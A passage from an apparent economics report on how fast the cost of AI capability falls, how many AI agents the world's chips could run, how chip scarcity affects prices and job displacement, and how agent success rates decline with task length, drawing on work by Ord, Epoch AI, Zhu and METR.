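But money already committed to salaries can't pay for tokens. Unless a firm employs fewer people or sells more, an agent that saves time adds to the firm's costs in the current year. A finance department may therefore restrict an agent that is cheap for the work it does, which slows adoption a little even when premise 1 is false.

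### The price of a fixed capability

Ord compared models that were each among the best when they came out, so his figures don't measure how the price of a given ability changes after a model first reaches it. Economists of AI often track this with a fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price of reaching a stated level of performance on a given date.

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, makes this reply to Ord. It mainly addresses another of his essays, on reinforcement learning, a training method where developers have a model practise tasks and reward its successes. Ord argued that this training helps largely by enabling models to make good use of longer reasoning, so each gain in ability adds a cost that users pay on every task. Epoch accepts much of this but argues that the cost soon falls.

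The price of running an agent can fall in several ways. Developers train small models to match older large ones, often by distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate the large one's output. Engineers reduce the computation needed to produce each token. Newer models can also reach an answer in fewer tokens, and newer chips do more work per dollar.

On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low-effort setting reached the same score with about 5 million. Each token from the newer model was nearly three times as expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates from this and other evidence that such costs usually fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. If the first AI able to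 copy the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 for the job, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A fivefold yearly fall would bring it to $2,000 after two years.

Epoch also warns that a model may need some minimum size to work well as a general agent, however its developers train it. Heavily distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks but seem more likely to fail on work unlike what they trained on. A cheap model can therefore match an expensive one's score and still be less useful. If an employer has to keep the larger model for awkward cases, the price of the ability the employer needs falls more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

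Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the decline with more data. For models on sale between April 2024 and November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged. They then fitted an equation of this form:

log P = a + b logit(s) + ct

Here P is the price of running the whole benchmark, s is the model's score and t is the date in years. The logit, the logarithm of s/(1 − s), accounts for how much harder it becomes to gain a point as scores approach 100%. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year. For models that offered the best available combination of price and score, the factor was about five to ten on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks. It was almost half that when every model was included. The programming estimate rests on only 21 observations.

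How fast the price fell depended heavily on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues also found support for Ord's worry. The price of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, and longer tasks can't explain the increase because a benchmark's tasks stay the same from year to year. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. In the most extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people can solve in minutes. So some abilities first appear at a price far above what a person would be paid for the same work, then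 become cheaper very quickly.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a longer study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, which estimated that the price fell 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games, with data from 2023 onwards, and found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, they counted the tokens each model used as well as the price per token. Answering a GPQA Diamond question at a fixed level of accuracy cost 30 cents with o3 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, about 725 times less.

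The price of an ability falls more slowly as the ability gets older. Across the five benchmarks, the price fell by an average of 66% a quarter just after a model first reached a given level, and by 32% a quarter two years later. If sustained for a year, those rates would cut the price about 75-fold and fivefold, respectively. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer an ability can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, the early fall comes from both shrinking profits and lower costs.

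Developers may also train models to do well on specific benchmarks, which would exaggerate the measured fall in price. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that prices fell faster on tests without randomised elements, which are easier to prepare for, as we would expect if this had happened.

### Why the price indices disagree

Studies of the price per token show much larger declines. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the price falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on advanced science questions. The price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell about 19-fold a year, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024, based on figures from Stanford's AI Index repeated in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

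An employer pays for finished work, and the price of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. If a new model's tokens cost a tenth as much but it uses five times as many, the task costs half as much. On FrontierMath, tokens became more expensive while the work became cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimate of how fast prices fall partly to counting tokens, since recent models reason at length before they answer. They also left out the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and included almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

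*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, August 2026, revised November 2026) reports a much slower decline, based on 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Prices of models already on sale fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Companies seldom cut a model's price after launch and instead release better models at similar prices. With capability held constant, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

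| Source | What the price covers | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | Three years | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | A completed task from the cheapest model at a fixed score | From 2023 | 13 times |
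| Zhu | Tokens at constant capability, across the models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |

Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that a careful buyer would avoid, while the threshold studies assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Real firms do not switch every month, because they must first test each new model with their own files and software. Their savings probably lie between the two estimates.

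Switching doesn't explain the whole gap. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a given level of capability, and its price per token fell by a factor of only about 1.6 or 2.3 a year, depending on the level. The rest of the gap may come from the later period he studied, his broader measure of capability and his use of token prices, which don't reflect any savings from models that need fewer tokens.

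His results are sensitive to how he measures capability. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models with newer ones showed signs that models may have seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it did change the capability gaps between them, which determine how much of a price the index attributes to quality. Prices fell by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.4 a year across the variants he tried. Half of the decline in his main estimate came in two months of 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

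Zhu withdrew his first version's result on the price per completed task because the data could not show whether that price had risen or fallen. He had only one token count for each model, taken in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. His data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's frontier, and they neither confirm nor contradict the 13-fold figure.

### How long a high price delays replacement

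Suppose a system first appears at R times the pay of the person who does the same work, and that its price then falls by a factor of f each year. After t years it costs R/f^t times the person's pay. It reaches parity when f^t = R, which gives

t = ln R / ln f

| Initial cost, as a multiple of pay | f = 1.7 | f = 3 | f = 5 | f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
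| 100 | 9.0 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000 | 13.5 years | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 40,000 | 20.8 years | 9.6 years | 6.6 years | 4.6 years |

The first column of delays uses Zhu's rate, and the last two span the range given by Epoch and by Gundlach and colleagues. A factor of three is close to what Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their estimate as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. The bottom row is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's case of a system that costs $1 million an hour when the threshold is $25.

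The delay grows with the logarithm of the initial price, so a very high initial price adds less time than one might expect. Making the first system ten times as expensive adds one year if the price falls tenfold each year (f = 10), 1.4 years at f = 5 and 2.1 years at f = 3. The rate of decline matters more. For a system that starts at 100 times a person's pay, the delay is two years at the fastest rate in the table and nine at the slowest.

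In Ord's most expensive case, o3 cost $350 an hour, just under three times as much as the engineer. Even that price would fall to the engineer's rate in about eight months if prices dropped by a factor of five each year (f = 5), or in a year at f = 3.

Parity is only a rough threshold, since an unreliable system has to cost less than the person to be worth trying. If a system succeeds half the time and checking it costs a fifth of the person's pay, its running cost has to fall to 30% of that pay. This adds about nine months to the delay at f = 5 and a little over a year at f = 3.

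The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. In Emberson and Roodman's data, prices fall fastest just after an ability appears. If the quarterly decline shrank evenly from 66% to 32% over two years, a price would fall 100-fold in about 16 months, compared with 22 months at a steady 13-fold a year. Those figures come from benchmarks, though, and an employer who can't use the cheap models because they are too brittle will wait longer for the same drop.

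A constant delay before new abilities become affordable postpones the changes they bring but doesn't make those changes more gradual. If every new ability becomes affordable exactly three years after it first appears, employers get the same sequence of abilities at the same speed, three years late. Governments that watch the frontier do have three years' warning. Affordable abilities arrive at a slower rate than new ones only if the delay grows.

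This is why the dispute over Ord's trend matters more than the dispute over his dollar figures. Suppose that each year's best systems start at g times the previous year's multiple of human pay. Abilities that appear a year apart then become affordable

1 + ln g / ln f

years apart. If the starting multiple doubles every year and prices fall fivefold, the interval is about 1.4 years, or 17 months. Rising hourly costs would therefore slow the spread of new abilities by nearly a third. If the ratio to human cost has no upward trend, as METR's task data suggest, g is 1 and high prices cause no slowing of this kind.

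Prices could also fall more slowly than they have so far. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If chips kept improving at that rate but software stopped improving, a system that started at 100 times a person's pay would take 11 to 12 years to cost the same as the person. Buyers might not get all of that improvement while chips are scarce, because a company that can already sell all its computing gains little by cutting prices. According to Epoch AI, demand still exceeded supply in November 2026.

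## How many AI workers could the world's chips run?

The supply of chips limits how many people a cheap AI worker can replace. If the first system able to do general work cost $5 an hour to run, but the world's AI chips could run only 20,000 copies, most employers would not get one. Those who did would pay far more than $5 an hour, because they would be bidding against everyone else.

### Hardware-limited and software-limited arrival

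*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from several earlier writers' forecast that processing power greater than the human brain's will become cheap within a few decades, that programmers will then need at most two more decades to write human-level software, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. The number of copies at the start depends on whether hardware or software arrives last.

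In a hardware-limited arrival, developers know how to build the system before any computer is big enough to run it. Only the largest and most expensive computers can run it at first, so the first copies are few and costly, and their number grows only as fast as chips become more plentiful and improve. In a software-limited arrival, cheap hardware has been accumulating for years to run other programs, so a great many copies can start work at once when someone writes the software. The argument against a fast takeoff depends on the arrival being roughly hardware-limited.

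For a long time, the only way to guess which case was more likely was to estimate how much processing the brain does. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, calculated what hardware matching several of these estimates would cost at the time. The estimates came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and a study by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom of copying a brain at different levels of detail. The last column of the table applies the same estimates to the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts that stock at the equivalent of just over 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. The calculation uses Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's assumption that each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations per second.

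| Estimate | Operations per second | Price per hour, 2015 | Copies on the chips of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | 500 million |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | 1.5 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, least detail | 10^18 | $100,000 | 15,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, more detail | 10^22 | $1 billion | 1 or 2 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, most detail | 10^25 | $1 trillion | None |

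By Moravec's estimate, the hardware to match a brain has cost less than a $100-an-hour worker since about 2009, and only the software has been missing. By the most demanding estimate, hardware would not reach that price until 2055, even if it kept getting ten times cheaper every four years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own estimate of 10^20 to 10^21 operations implies that the world's chips could have run between 15 and 150 human-level workers in January 2026.

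Existing models allow a calculation that needs no theory of the brain. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, where a parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model. Running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. So if a developer trains a model on D tokens in T seconds, the same chips can afterwards run it at up to

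3D/T tokens per second

The size of the model cancels out because a larger model needs more chips both to train and to run. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens over 100 days, the formula gives about 7 million tokens per second. People type about one token a second and read about five, so ten a second is a generous allowance for one worker's reading, writing and thinking. At that rate, the developer could run about 700,000 workers when training finished.

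That is a software-limited arrival, but changing one assumption makes it the other kind. If the first human-level system has to reason so long that it uses 1,000 times as many tokens as a person, the same chips run 700 workers. The formula also overestimates the number of workers, because chips usually run a model less efficiently than they train it, for reasons related to memory.

### What a rack of chips can serve

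Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's newest chips could produce. It covers the 3.4 million Blackwell chips in GB200 and GB300 systems that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that all of them sit in racks of 72 and run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters that is about as capable as the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

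To write a token, a GB200 rack has to read the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass takes 0.87 milliseconds. In the same pass, it can add a token to many users' answers, which engineers call batching. Each extra user adds some reading, because every new token also requires the rack to read stored data about that user's whole conversation. For a conversation of about 8,500 tokens, this data takes up about 0.28 gigabytes.

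Suppose B users each submit 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. Epoch's idealised figures for the whole batch, in thousandths of a second, are

memory time = 869 + 0.5B

computing time = 1.5B

The rack reads memory and computes at the same time, so the slower of the two determines its speed. With 100 users, reading memory takes 919 millionths of a second, and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. With 870 users, the two take equally long, and output reaches about 670,000 tokens per second. Beyond that point computing is the limit, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer. Real racks produce less than this. Epoch fitted its model to 111 test runs and estimated about 400,000 tokens per second for a GB200 rack with requests of this length.

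Longer requests sharply reduce output because they require more notes and more processing. The last column below divides Epoch's totals by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed it thinks users will accept.

| Tokens in and out per request | Output tokens per second, all Blackwell chips | Sessions at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 6 billion | 170 million |
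| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 500 million | 14 million |

The same chips could therefore serve half a billion people chatting, or 14 million agents with long records to read. The bottom row matters most for replacing workers, and it has become the more typical case. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that by August 2026, long agent jobs dominated the traffic on chips that serve customers.

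But the bottom row probably understates how many agents the chips could run. Epoch treats each request as a single exchange, so in its calculation the rack processes all 128,000 tokens afresh for every 1,000 it writes. A working agent mostly reuses text the model has already processed. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that stored text accounts for more than 85% of the tokens that agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Storing processed text saves computing but takes up memory for as long as the agent is working, so memory becomes the scarce resource.

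Epoch expected capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, but Li found faster growth in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026). The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch does not expect this pace to last, because moving from the older H200 chip to the GB300 multiplied the capacity of each chip by eight, whereas the next generation should multiply it by only about 2.2. The index also measures potential rather than actual output. In a check with the model Kimi K3, GB300 chips delivered about half the output that Epoch's model predicted.

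### From chips to agents

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count agents instead of tokens. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code. They start with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory fitted next to an AI chip, because they think it limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They use projected shipments of this memory between 2025 and 2027 to calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips the industry could build, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can serve at once.

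That second number comes from serving benchmarks such as AA-AgentPerf, which NVIDIA describes on its technical blog. The testers replay recorded coding jobs, with requests that average about 27,000 tokens, and add agents until the system can no longer keep each one above a set speed. The replay includes the pauses while an agent waits for a tool to finish, when the chip can serve other agents.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists the result as 33 million to 171 million agents running frontier models at the same time. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model, the same hardware would run about 1.9 billion. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls this figure the upper bound. Switching to the cheaper model multiplies the number of agents by between 11 and 58, as much as two to three years of growth in chip supply would at Epoch's rate. An employer who needs frontier ability can't make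 that switch, so the scarcity of AI workers depends heavily on how good they have to be.

These counts assume that every chip runs agents, but developers need many of the chips for training and experiments, and Li and Bye note that delays in building data centres could keep some of the hardware offline beyond 2027. Outsiders know little about how large the closed frontier models are, which is probably one reason for the fivefold range.

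Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how many AI researchers the leading company in the *AI 2027* scenario could run in 2027. He expected the company to control 15–20% of the world's AI computing and spend 6% of that share on running them, or about 1% of the world total. It would run 300,000 copies early in the year and 600,000 at the end, although his summary gives about a million. At that rate, all the world's AI chips could run 30 million to 60 million copies, which is within Li and Bye's range. The agreement is loose, since Dean assumed specialised chips and much faster copies.

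Dean also shows that running copies faster reduces their total output. He imagines 1,000 specialised chips running a model with 10 trillion parameters. They could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or they could spread each instance of the model over ten chips and run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times as fast, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. A call centre would choose the first arrangement, while a company with a problem that a single copy must work through step by step might accept the second.

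His forecast of the chip supply has held up fairly well so far. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch counted about 15 million in January 2026. But his growth rate of 2.25-fold a year looks low compared with the 3.3-fold a year since 2022 that Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

If the first system able to do general work needs no more computing than a frontier agent does today, there will be enough chips to run tens of millions of copies when it arrives. If it needs 1,000 times as much, the hardware shipped through 2027 will run between 33,000 and 171,000 copies, and supply growing 3.4-fold a year would take between five and six years to close that 1,000-fold gap. Reductions in the computing needed per task would shorten the wait. The chip counts don't show which case is closer to the truth, but hardware will limit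 the arrival only if human-level work turns out to need far more computing than agents' work does now, for instance because the system has to reason for very long stretches or try a problem hundreds of times.

### From agents to working hours

An agent can run for 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent supplies the hours of 4.2 employees. Li and Bye use this ratio to convert 33–171 million agents into roughly 140–700 million full-time workers. They compare this with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

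Two adjustments bring the figure closer to actual work. Let A be the number of agents the chips can hold, u the share of chips that do paid work, and s the hours of human work that an agent gets through in an hour. The full-time equivalent is then

W = 4.2 × A × u × s

Li and Bye use 20% as a conservative value of u when they estimate revenue. The value of s varies with the job. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, guesses that agents write code and reports 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Agents do much worse when they have to click through software made for people. The post cites research in which agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

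| Agents the chips can hold | Half human speed | Human speed | Ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 14 million workers | 28 million workers | 280 million workers |
| 171 million | 72 million workers | 144 million workers | 1.4 billion workers |

With u at 20%, the estimate ranges from 14 million to 1.4 billion workers. Most of that range comes from the assumed speed, and there is much less evidence about speed than about chips. The table's figures also include failed work. An agent that succeeds half the time supplies half as much useful work, even before subtracting the damage from its failures.

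People also have to assign the agents' work and check the results. In GDPval, reviewers took 109 minutes to check a task that had taken an expert 404 minutes. At that pace, a full-time reviewer can check 22 tasks a week, which represent about 148 hours of expert work. A single agent running day and night at human speed produces 168 hours of work a week. The 6.6 million agents behind the top row of the table would therefore need about 7.5 million reviewers, or 75 million if the agents worked ten times as fast. Unless employers check much less or use AI systems to do the checking, they will run out of reviewers before they run out of chips, and much of the agents' theoretical capacity to work at night will go unused.

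### What scarcity does to the price

When customers want more agents than the chips can run, the price rises above the running cost until demand falls to what the chips can supply. Suppose the chips can run 8 million agents at a cost of $5 an hour each. Employers have 4 million jobs in which an agent is worth $200 an hour to them, 5 million in which it is worth $80, and 20 million in which it is worth $15. Agents fill all of the $200 jobs and four-fifths of the $80 jobs, and the price settles at about $80 an hour. People keep the $15 jobs, even though running an agent costs only $5 an hour.

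If the number of agents then grows 3.4-fold in a year, to about 27 million, the price falls to $15 and agents take over 18 million of the 20 million low-value jobs within that year. The chip shortage delays the loss of these jobs but also makes it more sudden, because employers who would have switched gradually as the running cost fell all switch once chips become plentiful.

Epoch AI saw signs of such a shortage in May 2026. Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens per second, and an outside estimate for all providers was about 5 billion, counting both input and output. Both totals had been growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply. If demand starts at a tenth of capacity and both keep growing at these rates, demand will reach capacity in a little over two years. Epoch also estimated that if every programmer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at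 Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The Blackwell chips could easily supply that for short requests but would struggle with long ones.

Epoch expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models. Those models would go to the most productive uses, such as programming, while everyone else would move to smaller ones. Because small models improve quickly, most users might notice little loss of quality. Anthropic had already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. Such rationing can matter more to an employer than the posted price, since a firm can't hand a department's work to an agent that stops partway through the workday.

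Manufacturers can't relieve a shortage quickly. Business Today's *AI agents are coming for every day tasks* cites Goldman Sachs's estimate that a new chip factory may take about three years to build. Tom's Hardware reports that the memory maker Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

The demand figures are much less reliable than the supply figures. They mix large and small models, and they cover a period in which prices fell and providers added AI to products such as web search without users asking for it. Goldman Sachs forecast that the world's token use would grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to about 120 quadrillion a month. That is 2.2-fold a year, well below the growth in supply. If token use instead grew tenfold a year from the outside estimate that Epoch used, it would reach Goldman's figure for 2030 in about a year. The two forecasts can't both be right, and if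 Goldman's is, the world will have spare chips.

Li and Bye take the possibility of a glut seriously. If a fifth of the hardware shipped through 2027 served paying customers at current prices, it would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either customers will spend several times more than that trend implies, or prices will fall, or chips will sit idle. In a glut, the number of AI copies would no longer keep AI from replacing workers, so any limit would have to come from employers' own reasons for caution.

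In a shortage, chips go first to whoever values them most, and the bidders include AI companies that want them for their own research. Scarcity can therefore keep agents out of ordinary offices for years with little effect on the most highly valued uses.

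## How unreliable are AI agents, and how does error grow with the length of a task?

Even if agents are cheap and plentiful, an employer needs to know how often they get the work wrong. The break-even formula uses a single success rate, p, but an agent's success rate depends heavily on the length of the task. An agent that completes nearly every five-minute task may fail at nearly every two-week one.

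### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current test has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hired skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they could, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It relied mainly on experts' estimates for the rest. Each agent attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

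METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. In a note from March on the assumptions behind the measure, METR (2026) gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

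All these lengths are human working times, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster. The people whose work set these times had no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code might need much less. The tasks are self-contained and precisely specified. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

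A January note by one of the original study's main authors lists further limits (METR, 2026). Horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks where an agent must look at a screen and click are 40 to 100 times shorter. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

An agent with a 50% success rate might have an even chance at every task, or it might always complete the same half of the tasks and always fail the rest. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, is somewhere in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

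### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple reason why success falls with length. A long task is a chain of smaller ones, and the agent has to get through all of them. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent goes wrong in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not gone wrong so far. If this rate is the same throughout, success declines with the length of the task in the way that a radioactive sample decays over time, and the 50% horizon, T50, is the agent's half-life:

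S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t. An agent with a T50 of one hour has about a 1.15% chance of going wrong for each minute the work would take a human. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so this agent completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

To find the horizon for any success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and take logarithms:

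t = T50 × ln(1/p) / ln 2

The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, T50 (0.223/0.693). The 99% horizon is 1/69 of T50 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/690, and each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. An agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would therefore succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes.

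Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he did not run a formal statistical test. He also noticed that people did not follow the curve. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been better at correcting earlier mistakes. The human results also pool people of different abilities, and a group's success rate declines more slowly than any one person's because the weakest fail first.

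### A falling chance of failure

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate either. Gus Hamilton had reanalysed METR's data in January with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of survival times:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1, as it does for an ageing machine. Hamilton's estimates of k mostly clustered around 0.6, and Ord changed his mind because they were significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because an extra adjustable number always improves the fit.

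The horizon formula gains an exponent:

t = T50 × (ln(1/p) / ln 2)^(1/k)

If k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times T50 and the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of T50. The agent with a 12-hour T50 would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 37 seconds or less.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Human testers (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of T50 | 99% | 96% | 88% |
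| 1/10 of T50 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times T50 | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 times T50 | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Hamilton's result implies that agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant hazard rate would predict. All the curves pass through 50% at T50, so a hazard rate that falls during the task has to start above the constant rate. A short task falls entirely within this riskier period, but an agent that survives it on a long task faces a lower risk for the rest. The human column shows the same effect more strongly, which suggests that people would be more likely than an agent to complete very long tasks even if both had the same T50.

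The rate may fall because some tasks are harder per minute than others, as Ord pointed out in 2025, rather than because agents become steadier as they work. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on one kind of task and ten minutes on another, and the test contains equal numbers of each at every length. The hazard rate is constant within each kind. Overall, the agent completes about 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. If a single constant rate applied to all tasks, a 47% success rate at one hour would fall to 22% at two hours. GPT-5 always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others of similar length, which suggests that at least part of the decline in the hazard rate comes from such a mixture. If so, an employer may be able to learn which tasks the agent can't do and keep those for people.

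Nobody yet knows agents' 99% horizon, the length of task they can complete 99% of the time. According to Ord, METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain. METR estimated in a January note that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost all of them free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

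### How long are 80% horizons, and how fast do they grow?

METR does publish 80% horizons. The last two columns of the table show what each hazard model would predict from the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Predicted, k = 1 | Predicted, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (old task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min | 44 min |
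| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 49 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h or more | 3 h 6 min | 5 h 9 min or more | 2 h 25 min or more |

The 80% figure for Mythos Preview comes from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

The comparison doesn't test either hazard model, because both horizons in each row come from the same logistic curve. That curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks affect the 80% horizon and results on very easy tasks affect the 50% horizon. According to METR's March note, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes would reduce its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine but nearly double its 80% horizon, to more than two hours. The 50% horizon would fall because a few failures on very easy tasks force the fitted curve to be shallow, and a shallow curve stays above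 50% for longer.

METR also fitted a Weibull curve to Opus 4.6 itself, which allows a more direct comparison. Its figures imply a 50% horizon of about 11 hours and an 80% horizon of just under 70 minutes, which corresponds to a k of about 0.5. When METR tested different curves on tasks left out of the fit, the Weibull curve predicted results about as well as the standard logistic one, but a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. In that version, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so much of the variation between rows in the table may be noise.

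The longest measurements are unstable because the suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, reduces the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven. METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, which is why Mythos Preview has only a lower bound. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had made all the curves too shallow and generally lowered 80% horizons, so the 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 is probably too short.

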